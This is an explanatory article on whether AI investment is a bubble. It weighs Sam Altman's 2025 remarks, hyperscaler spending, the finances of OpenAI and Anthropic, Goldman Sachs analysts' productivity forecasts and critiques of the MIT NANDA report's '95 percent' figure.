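# The AI Investment Bubble Debate: Skeptics, Defenders and the Dot-Com Comparison

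## What Sam Altman said in August 2025, and what counts as a bubble

In the AI bubble debate, investors, economists and technology executives disagree about whether companies are spending more on artificial intelligence than they will earn back, and whether the share prices that depend on that spending are too high. The debate took shape in 2024, after the race that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had led to a boom in building data centers, which house the specialized chips that run AI models. Skeptics compare the boom with the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when investors bid up "dot-com" shares and then lost most of their money. Defenders answer that this time the sales are real and growing fast.

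The best-known remark in the debate came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a dinner with ten reporters at Dalida, a San Francisco restaurant, on August 14, 2025. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 and cut off access to older models that many users had grown attached to. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, a column by one of the guests, treats the invitation as damage control. Altman spoke on the record, which is unusual for such dinners.

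Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*, gives the main quotations, which The Verge had reported first. Altman said that in a bubble, smart people get overexcited about "a kernel of truth", as they did about the internet, which really was important. He thought investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He called some startup valuations "insane", citing companies with three employees that raise hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought some investors would get "very burnt", but that the value AI created in the long run would outweigh their losses. He also said to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers before long. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, adds his reason for the spending, which was that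 OpenAI already had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

Altman's examples were private startups, whose shares the public cannot buy. His phrase "investors as a whole" was broader, and within days commentators were applying the remark to the stock market. OpenAI was itself one of the expensive private companies. *Sam Altman might be right* (Edwards, 2025) quotes a JPMorgan note that put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $13 billion and described a possible sale of existing shares at a valuation of $500 billion, or about 38 times revenue. The valuation in March had been $300 billion. Money from a sale of existing shares goes to employees and early investors, not to the company. OpenAI raised $40 billion in new money in 2025, according to *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), a paper from the asset manager GMO.

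Wall Street was mostly unconcerned. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, told Nolan that there could be "froth" in private AI companies but no bubble. He compared the moment to 1996 rather than 1999 and expected technology shares to keep rising for at least two to three years. Since Altman had been talking mainly about private companies, the two men disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners pointed to the earnings growth of the largest technology companies and advised clients to stay fully invested. Others in finance had already gone further than Altman. In July, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, had argued that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 index were more overvalued than their counterparts at the dot-com peak. AI shares fell in the week after the dinner, though an MIT report on failed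 company trials of AI was also circulating then.

OpenAI's valuation has risen considerably since then. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. By early December, it had lowered both the valuation and the amount it sought but was still struggling to raise the money, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI responded that it was in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, without repeating or withdrawing Altman's judgment on investors.

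### Four questions in one remark

Altman's two answers look contradictory only if "is AI a bubble?" is a single question. It contains at least four:

- Does the technology work?
- Do the businesses that use it profit from it?
- Do the companies that build it earn back what they spend?
- Do share prices match what those companies will go on to earn?

Altman was sure of the technology but doubtful about prices. He announced trillions in spending, but in the reported remarks he did not explain how OpenAI would recover it or whether its customers were making money. Earlier in 2025, the investor Ray Dalio had similarly said, in a comment Nolan quotes, that a technology can succeed while the investments in it fail.

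The answers can differ because money changes hands several times between chatbot users and chipmakers. Consumers mostly pay for subscriptions. Businesses often pay by the token, the small unit of data providers use to meter a model's work. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributes most of the revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, to such metered use. Advertisers began paying too in February 2026, when OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT. Some of this money goes directly to the model companies, which train AI models and sell access to them. Some passes through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which resell the models on their cloud platforms.

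Computing power is the model companies' largest expense. They rent much of it from the same three cloud companies, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, and some from smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. The hyperscalers pay construction firms, electricity suppliers and chip makers, above all Nvidia. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in model companies that buy from them, which critics call circular financing.

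One link in this chain can gain at another's expense. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The lower prices saved money for businesses that use AI but made it harder for Anthropic to earn back its spending. The strategist Gerard Minack, quoted in Grantham's paper, observes that a seller of equipment reports its whole profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over years. Chip makers can therefore report record earnings long before anyone knows whether users will pay enough to cover the chips.

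### Spending and revenue in 2026

Four companies do most of the building: the three hyperscalers and Meta, which builds mainly for its own products. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. It passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For the full year the four expect to spend $720–740 billion:

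- Amazon, $220 billion
- Google, $195–205 billion
- Microsoft, $170 billion
- Meta, $135–145 billion

Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts that at nearly three times the 2024 level. The totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so the AI part is somewhat smaller. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The same four companies and the software company Oracle have promised even more for later years, committing more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, who cites Bloomberg.

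Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the quarter when the four builders spent $210 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new data centers should last for years and also serve other customers and the builders' own products, but it still gives an idea of how much growth the builders are counting on.

Anthropic's accounts are better documented because it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares in November 2026. Its revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

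Headlines have often used a much larger figure, Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Very little of it is money spent. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of what it owes on the notes, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, explains that the same effect made up $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sets these losses aside, notes a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and calls the company profitable. That is a bit of an overstatement, because Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over nine months, but the $104 billion figure is more misleading.

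The larger risk is how much Anthropic has promised to pay. MarketWatch reports commitments of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing or draw on its reserves to meet even one year of these bills. The danger is not immediate, because the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

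OpenAI is still private, so its figures reach the public through investors and the press. It told investors that third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Press reports put its operating loss at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The lower figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

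| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.95 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss, share-based pay included | about $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, share-based pay left out | −109% | +15% (donation charge also left out) |
| Reported by | The Information, 金融界 | Nolan, MarketWatch |

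The revenue figures make Anthropic look slightly larger relative to OpenAI than it is. When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, the platform keeps a share. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic counts some of these sales at the full price, while OpenAI counts some of them after the platform's cut. This accounting difference is far too small to explain the gap in losses. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and holds about $130 billion.

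Many of the revenue figures in circulation are run-rates, which companies calculate by scaling up sales from a recent month or quarter, sometimes a single day, to a full year. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period. In May 2026 Anthropic disclosed a run-rate of $47 billion. That figure was sound, since the booked revenue in its prospectus for April to June, times four, comes to $46 billion. Quartz (2026) compares the $47 billion with "$10 billion in annual revenue" for 2025, which cannot be booked revenue. Going by the growth rate in the prospectus, Anthropic earned only about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It would have had to earn $7.5 billion in the last three months, but it earned less than $5 billion in the following quarter. The $10 billion was almost certainly a run-rate too, and the comparison makes Anthropic's growth look slower than it was.

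OpenAI's run-rate deserves more suspicion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, a fifth below OpenAI's target. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI calculates its run-rate by adding a projection of the coming year's usage to its subscription income. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Its booked third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives $40 billion.

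### Three ways to define the danger

Most people who say "bubble" mean a price well above the value of the earnings that will follow. For a company whose earnings grow at a steady rate and go to its shareholders, finance textbooks offer a shortcut:

fair price = next year's earnings ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors require 8 percent a year and earnings grow at 5 percent, a fair price is 33 times earnings. But the growth rate is a guess about decades to come, and at 7 percent the fair price rises to 100 times earnings, so an optimist and a pessimist can defend very different prices from the same accounts. Edwards uses a stricter test, under which a classic bubble needs assets that will never be worth their price, or are worth close to nothing, like Dutch tulip bulbs in 1637. He concluded that AI is clearly not a bubble by that test, though many technology shares still looked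 too expensive. OpenAI's price has become less extreme relative to its revenue. The $1.25 trillion it sought in November 2026 was 25 times its annualized revenue, down from 38 times in August 2025. But that multiple is a poor guide to OpenAI's value, because the company loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in.

GMO has always defined a bubble without using forecasts, as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. A standard deviation measures how widely prices usually scatter around the trend. If they scattered in a bell curve, they would be that far above it only about 2 percent of the time. Jeremy Grantham, GMO's co-founder, writes that the firm studied more than 300 such episodes, and that every one in large developed stock markets had ended with prices back on the old trend, including the American peaks of 1929, 1972 and 2000. The exceptions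 were in oil after 1970 and in developing markets such as India.

By this rule, the US market has been in a bubble for years. Prices peaked in December 2021 and fell by a quarter in 2022, as the rule would suggest, but Grantham acknowledges that they climbed again after ChatGPT appeared, without having returned to trend. An investor who sold on the signal would have missed the AI boom. The rule also doesn't include earnings, so a lasting rise in profits would trigger it just as a mania would.

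In *The AI boom*, an August 2026 post on the European Central Bank's blog, five of the bank's economists argue instead that a correction is likely even if today's prices are perfectly rational (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). The post gives their own views, not the bank's. They draw on work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, and the mechanism has two steps.

Uncertainty about earnings growth first pushes prices up. Suppose a company's earnings will grow at either 3 or 7 percent, with even odds. At a required return of 8 percent, the company is worth 20 times earnings in the first case and 100 times in the second, so a rational buyer pays the average, 60. Steady growth of 5 percent would justify only 33. The price is higher under uncertainty because faster growth would add far more to the company's value than slower growth would take away.

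While the technology is a small experiment, investors can protect themselves by owning other things. Once it spreads and the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hit everything they own, so they demand a higher return for bearing that risk. Say the technology succeeds and growth turns out to be 7 percent, but the required return rises to 10 percent. The price then falls by almost half, to 33 times earnings, despite the technology's success.

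The drop is not guaranteed. If the required return had stayed at 8 percent, the price would have risen to 100 times earnings. Andersson and colleagues accept that strong enough profit growth can outweigh a higher risk premium, though they say the premium usually prevailed in past cases, from railways to the internet. They also cite the more familiar explanation, overconfident investors, which also leads to a fall, possibly a steeper one. The forecast is weak because it gives neither a date nor a size for the drop. The economists themselves point out that valuations could go much higher first and stay above today's level even after the correction, so it is hard to see what would prove them wrong.

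A fall of the rational kind would not show that a bubble in the ordinary sense had existed, since buyers would have paid a reasonable price for what they knew, but they would lose money all the same. Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion of US technology shares, increasingly through cheap index funds, and Andersson and colleagues doubt that all of them realize how much their investments depend on a few companies.

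## Goldman Sachs's 2024 report and its lead skeptic's review two years later

On June 25, 2024, fourteen months before Altman's dinner, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a report that brought doubts about AI spending to a wide audience. Technology companies, utilities and others were then planning to spend about $1 trillion on data centers, chips and the power grid over the coming years. *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024) presented both sides of the argument. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected little economic benefit within ten years, and Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, doubted that the companies spending the money would earn it back. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs and its analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan thought the spending would eventually pay off. Other contributors considered whether shortages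 would slow the boom. Toshiya Hari and two colleagues expected a chip shortage lasting several years, and Brian Janous, a former head of energy at Microsoft, expected the same for electricity.

People who knew the report only from the press could easily have thought that Goldman had given up on AI. 404 Media ran the headline "Goldman Sachs: AI Is Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable". The bank had encouraged this reading. TheWrap noted that the report's editors had put the skeptical Acemoglu interview at the top, and a follow-up article from Goldman Sachs featured only Acemoglu and Covello when introducing the report.

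### Half a percent or nine percent

Acemoglu and Briggs both estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the journal version of the paper behind the interview, starts from Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

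For the share of tasks, Acemoglu combined two studies. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, and Thompson and colleagues that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of such tasks within ten years. For the saving, he averaged two more studies, in which AI cut labor costs by 27 percent. Labor makes up only a little over half of what the tasks cost, so the total saving is smaller:

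- 19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks
- 27% × 53% = about 14.4% saved on each task
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% higher TFP after ten years

The interview leaves out the step for labor's share, so multiplying the figures printed there gives 1.24 percent, almost twice Acemoglu's result of 0.66 percent. He then lowers that result to 0.53 percent because he expects AI to save less on hard tasks than on the easy ones in the studies. His estimate for GDP is higher, about 0.9 percent, because companies that automate also invest more in equipment.

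The 23 percent is the least reliable of these inputs. Thompson and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and Acemoglu applied their figure to AI in general. If every exposed task were worth automating, the same formula would give 2.9 percent. He also left out a study in which programmers with an AI assistant saved 56 percent, because he considered the task unusually simple and the assistant heavily trained on it.

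Briggs used a similar approach and arrived at 9.2 percent. He assumed that AI would automate 25 percent of tasks, and he counted gains that Acemoglu had left out, from displaced workers who move to new jobs and from tasks that did not exist before. His breakdown of the gap between the two estimates adds up to 8.7 percentage points:

| Where Briggs's assumptions differ from Acemoglu's | Points added to TFP |
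| --- | --- |
| Companies automate all exposed tasks, not only those that pay within ten years | 4.3 |
| Displaced workers find new jobs, and new tasks appear | 2.4 |
| AI saves more on each task | 0.9 |
| Workers who keep their jobs produce more | 0.8 |
| AI can affect a larger share of tasks | 0.3 |

The two men disagreed less than these numbers suggest. Briggs's TFP estimate of 9.2 percent is for an economy that has fully adopted AI, while Acemoglu's 0.53 percent covers only the next ten years. Briggs's GDP forecast, 6.1 percent by 2034, is about seven times Acemoglu's, whereas his TFP estimate is seventeen times as high. Briggs also accepted that automating many of these tasks was not yet cost-effective and might not be within a decade. Acemoglu told Nathan that they disagreed more about timing than about what the technology could ultimately do.

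They did disagree about new kinds of work. Briggs cited research by David Autor, Acemoglu's colleague at MIT, which found that 60 percent of workers now have occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu answered that this was "not a law of nature" and depended on which technologies people chose to build. The formula itself was hardly in dispute. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same one in 2024 with different numbers and reached a very different forecast.

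Acemoglu's estimates have barely changed since. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent and to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks, though his GDP estimate had risen slightly, to between 1 and 1.5 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) presents in Chinese translation, he argued that AI had yet to show up in the productivity statistics.

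Some economists think it has. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, whose research Acemoglu had used for his savings estimate, announced that the productivity take-off was "finally visible". Official estimates of US job growth in 2025 had been revised from 584,000 to 181,000 although the economy had kept expanding, so each worker seemed to be producing more. By contrast, the Apollo economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on jobs, productivity or inflation (Fortune, 2026). In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas changed sides in March after the data were revised upward.

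Slow hiring can have many causes, so the job figures prove little by themselves. But Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.05 percent a year, far too small to detect in national statistics. If Brynjolfsson and Imas are seeing AI's effects in the data, Acemoglu's estimate is much too low.

### Covello's trillion-dollar question

Covello focused less on the whole economy than on the companies buying the chips. He asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve if companies were going to spend $1 trillion on it. The internet had been cheap from the start, and Amazon could undersell the bookseller Barnes & Noble right away because it had no shops to pay for. In his view, AI instead replaced low-wage workers with extremely expensive machines. His team had found that AI could update historical data in their company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

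He also thought the industry was too sure that costs would fall. Chips had become cheaper for decades because rivals such as AMD forced Intel to keep improving, but Nvidia had held off every challenger in AI chips for ten years. He cited ASML, the only company able to make the most advanced chipmaking machines. Over twenty years, the price of its machines had risen from tens of millions of dollars to, in some cases, hundreds of millions.

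Even cheap AI might not make the businesses that use it richer. If one company can use a tool to cut its costs, so can its competitors, and they all pass the savings on to customers. Covello saw little chance that AI would raise revenue instead, because he did not think it would make employees smarter.

He still did not tell investors to sell. He expected fear of falling behind to keep the big technology companies spending, so he recommended the businesses that would receive the money: chip makers first, then utilities, then the hyperscalers. He guessed that enthusiasm might start to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025.

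Later accounts have changed this test. In 2026, Nathan remembered its time limit as 18 months to two years, and *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as an estimate of how long AI would take to pay off. Covello had asked only for uses, not profits, and AI narrowly met that standard. George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, dates the takeoff of coding agents, programs that do software work largely on their own, to the end of 2025.

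Sheridan thought the dollar totals frightened people unnecessarily. Cloud companies were putting more than 30 percent of their cloud revenue into capital spending, but the technology industry as a whole was spending about as much relative to revenue as in earlier booms. He also thought investors had become stricter since the 1990s. When Meta announced billions in AI spending without showing how it would earn the money back, its shares fell sharply.

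Rangan was confident because established companies with cheap capital and enormous customer bases were leading this boom, whereas many leaders of the 1990s boom had lacked both money and experience. He expected their finance chiefs to "tap the brakes" if returns disappointed. Neither analyst claimed that AI had an essential application yet, and Sheridan said he would worry more if no widely used consumer product appeared within 6 to 18 months.

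Even if AI proved profitable, shares might not be a good buy. Christian Mueller-Glissmann, another Goldman strategist, modeled several scenarios for the S&P 500 and found above-average long-run returns only in the most favorable one, in which AI considerably raises both growth and profits without causing inflation.

### One server, two lessons

Covello and Rangan drew opposite conclusions from the same example, a Sun Microsystems server that cost $64,000 in the late 1990s. Rangan pointed out that within three years, companies could match it with ordinary x86 chips and free software such as Linux for a fiftieth of the price. He expected the cost of AI to fall in the same way. Covello argued that the internet had needed very few of these servers compared with the number of expensive chips AI needs. He added that prices would have to fall dramatically before automation became affordable, and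 that AI also needed a costly expansion of the power grid.

Rangan was talking about the price of a given amount of computing and Covello about the total bill, and so far both have been right. Competition has pushed AI prices down, as Anthropic's discounts in the third quarter of 2026 show. Covello now advises companies to send simple, low-stakes work to open-source or lightweight models and save the expensive ones for work where mistakes are costly, a shift much like the one from Sun to Linux. But the total has grown from the $1 trillion in the 2024 report to the $7–8 trillion that Lee now expects the industry to spend on AI. Some customers' bills have grown too. Covello describes companies that suddenly have to find $50 million for a new model they had not planned for.

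Janous had explained in the 2024 report why cheaper computing might not lower the bill. When people can use a resource more efficiently, they tend to use more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox. He was talking about electricity, but chips seem to have followed the same pattern.

### What Covello changed his mind about

In May 2026 Covello published a review of his forecasts, which Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) summarizes. He then discussed it with Nathan and Lee in a podcast, Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026). He began with three things he had got wrong.

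The first was consumer adoption, which was much faster than he had expected. About 53 percent of people were using AI within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. This has removed Sheridan's worry about consumer products, though most users have free versions.

Covello also said he had expected the hyperscalers to cut capital expenditure if their shares lagged the market for long. The shares did lag, because the spending was reducing free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. The companies raised their spending anyway. However, Covello had also said in the 2024 interview that companies would keep spending until corporate profits weakened, and that forecast has held. Rangan's forecast has done worse, since disappointing returns have not led finance chiefs to slow spending.

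His third mistake was about the technology, which he now says has made "incredible progress". In 2024 he said AI often produced nonsense even when asked for a basic summary, and he doubted it would ever reason well enough to replace much human work. Acemoglu found it very hard at the time to imagine a language model that could develop solutions to a problem and test them. He thought AI might transform science in 20 to 30 years, with people still in charge.

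These claims about AI's abilities were wrong. In the podcast, Covello called some of today's models and agents "terrific", and Lee said agents are so powerful that companies need careful guardrails around them. Programming agents now write a solution, test it and correct it when it fails, which Acemoglu had found hard to imagine.

Better models alone do not refute Acemoglu's productivity estimate, which depends on how much ordinary work companies can automate at a profit. A computer can test much of a programmer's code, but few office tasks have such a clear test of success. Lee makes the same point about coding, which he considers probably the best application for AI, and he thinks its success will be hard to repeat elsewhere. In an October 2026 discussion, Acemoglu agreed that the models had "impressive capabilities" but suggested that the labs might be creating "distorted intelligence"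 rather than superintelligence (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

### Why he remained a skeptic

Covello said he was at least as skeptical about returns as before, "despite how incredible the technology is". He wrote that most companies using AI had yet to earn anything from it, citing the MIT study of company trials among other evidence. The models were often good enough, he said, but the companies' data sat in separate systems that did not work together. Model companies and hyperscalers were burning cash and borrowing more, and nearly all the profit was going to chip makers.

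Covello had followed chip companies for 16 years and had always seen them do well when their customers did well. This time they were prospering at their customers' expense, which he called "unprecedented and unsustainable". Either the customers would start to make money from AI or they would eventually buy fewer chips. Lee wondered whether this was new, since Cisco, Sun and Intel had also done very well early in the internet boom. Covello replied that the chip makers' position was still unusual.

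His description needs some qualification. The hyperscalers are very profitable, even if their AI spending uses up much of their cash. Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter when he recorded the podcast, though it returned to a loss in the next. Some of the imbalance also comes from the difference Minack pointed out in how sellers and buyers account for equipment.

His 2024 investment advice had worked well, as chip shares had beaten the market and most hyperscalers had not. He now recommended the hyperscalers. He argued that investors would value them more highly if business customers began to profit from AI, and that if customers did not, the hyperscalers could cut their spending a little and recover some cash. In his view, the recommendation would fail only if the hyperscalers kept spending heavily while the chip makers kept all the gains. The hyperscalers' capital spending did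 continue to climb over the following months.

Lee is much more optimistic about the technology, but he agreed that the builders would find it hard to recover their investment. His institute had looked at the profits AI could take from existing industries, such as advertising, and he concluded that even combined they would not repay $7–8 trillion. AI would also have to create new economic activity. Briggs had included such new work in his 2024 estimate and Acemoglu had left it out, so a large part of the optimistic case now depends on Briggs's assumption that AI will create it.

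Lee thought it could happen because it had happened with earlier technologies and AI was still young. Model companies had reached a level of revenue in about three years that had taken cloud companies 15 to 17 years. He saw extraordinary productivity gains at startups organized entirely around AI, and hoped that large companies would achieve similar gains once they had replaced their old systems and habits.

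But Lee also accepted Covello's old argument that competition could wipe out the gains. A company that adopts AI early may have an advantage only until its rivals catch up, after which customers get the benefit. Since refusing to adopt AI could put a company at a permanent disadvantage, every company may have to pay for it even if none earns higher profits. That would be good for the companies selling AI, unless competition wiped out their profits too.

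Covello reduced the dispute to whether businesses make or save money by using AI. He said there might be a problem if people were still saying "it's early" in two years. Nathan reminded him that he had set a similar deadline two years before.

### How much profit would be enough

In January 2026, Goldman strategist Ben Snider had estimated the profit that the big technology companies would need to justify their investment. Edwards (2026) reports in *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment* that analysts then expected these companies to average $500 billion a year in capex from 2025 to 2027. In the past, the companies had earned two or three times what they invested. To keep up the returns their investors were used to, they would need more than $1 trillion in yearly profit, but the consensus forecast for 2026 was $450 billion.

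The headline is harsher than Snider's calculation, which estimated what it would take to match past returns. Those returns were exceptionally good, and a company can fall short of them without losing money. The two profit figures also apply to different dates, since the companies would need to reach $1 trillion eventually, not immediately. If profits grew by 20 percent a year, they would rise from $450 billion to $1 trillion in four to five years. Snider expected some of the companies to succeed and others to fail.

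The spending estimate, however, is already out of date. Capex was about $400 billion in 2025, and the four largest builders now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. They would have to halve their spending in 2027 to bring the three-year average back to $500 billion. If they hold it steady, the average will be about $620 billion, and by Snider's ratio they would need more than $1.2 trillion in yearly profit. At 20 percent growth, that would take them five to six years.

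## The MIT NANDA report and whether companies profit from AI

The MIT study that Covello cited is the source of the best-known number in the debate, that 95 percent of companies get nothing from AI. Aditya Challapally, who works on AI at Microsoft, wrote it with startup founder Chris Pease, MIT professor Ramesh Raskar and MIT postdoctoral researcher Pradyumna Chari. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) presented its results in July 2025 as preliminary findings from Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), which builds infrastructure that lets AI agents from different makers find one another and work together.

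The MIT NANDA report drew on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all conducted between January and June 2025. Press accounts made the study look much larger. Estrada (2025) reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees in *MIT report*, the Fortune article that made the study famous, and other outlets repeated those numbers. Few readers could check them, because NANDA's website offered a request form instead of the report.

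### What the 5 percent refers to

The MIT NANDA report uses the figure of 5 percent for different things. It says that 95 percent of organizations are "getting zero return", then that 5 percent of AI pilots (limited trials inside a company) bring in millions, and later that 5 percent of custom AI tools reach production. A company that abandons nineteen tools and profits from the twentieth has a 95 percent failure rate for its tools, but it is not getting zero return.

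A single chart comes closest to being a source for the number. It separates general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from tools built for a particular task. The last row below follows from the two above it.

| Share of organizations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into use successfully | 40% | 5% |
| Success rate among those that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

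So a quarter of the organizations that tried a task-specific tool succeeded with it. The 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) compares this to counting people who have never been on a date as having failed marriages.

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objects that the chart does not make clear whether the 5 percent is a share of all organizations or only of those that ran pilots. It is more likely a share of all organizations. According to a note by the chart, the figures come from interviews, which covered 52 organizations. Five percent of 52 is two or three organizations, but only 20 percent, or about ten, ran pilots, and 5 percent of ten is less than one.

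The 25 percent isn't reliable either, because the numbers are so small. Three successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

Challapally and colleagues also found that tools bought from outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 percent. (Estrada wrote that in-house tools succeeded "one-third as often", but by the report's figures it was half as often.) These rates are hard to reconcile with the chart, since the overall rate should lie between them, not at 5 or 25 percent. A table in the same chapter labels nearly identical numbers as shares of deployments, which would mean that two-thirds of the successful tools were bought. If only three tools succeeded, that would be two bought and one built. Challapally and colleagues warn that companies that buy tools may differ in other ways from those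 that build them.

### How the authors defined success

The report defines success in two ways. Beside the chart, it defines a successful tool as one that users or executives said had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it defines success as use beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and the authors say they measured financial returns six months after the pilot.

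Under either definition, a tool can fall short without having earned "zero return". It might break even, or save staff time that nobody has converted into money. A procurement executive interviewed for the report said a tool might help scientists get their equipment faster, but that this benefit was too far removed from profit to justify buying it to the chief executive. Six months is also short for a large company, where successful projects took nine months or more to go from pilot to full use. The MIT NANDA report acknowledges that the short period may have made success rates look too low.

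But missing measurements don't show that the tools made money. Time saved adds to profit only if a company uses it to sell more, charge more or spend less. Wiblin, in turn, overstates the returns by concluding that a quarter of custom AI projects quickly turned a profit, because a project could also count as a success if users only described a productivity gain.

### Why pilots stalled, according to the authors

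Challapally and colleagues blame a "learning gap", meaning that most business tools did not retain feedback, adapt to a company's procedures or fit into the software its staff already used. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT because she could guide its output. She still would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, since it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

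Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, describes the gap as people not knowing how to use the tools and concludes that the technology was not the problem. But the MIT researchers complained mostly about the software. When they asked staff and executives what held pilots back, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and the quality of the models' output second. Most of the pilots also ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

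Only 40 percent of companies had bought a chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90 percent of companies regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work. Challapally and colleagues thought this made individuals more productive without improving company profits. Still, such widespread use is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was useless at work.

### Werbach's challenge and the conflict of interest

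Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, filled in NANDA's form, received nothing and eventually found a copy elsewhere. In a LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (Werbach, 2025), he called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. The interviewers' questions included whether the company had seen a measurable return from AI. The report gives no tally of the answers, and Werbach argued that the authors would surely have included one if 95 percent had said no. He guessed that they meant well but did not fully appreciate the standards of academic research.

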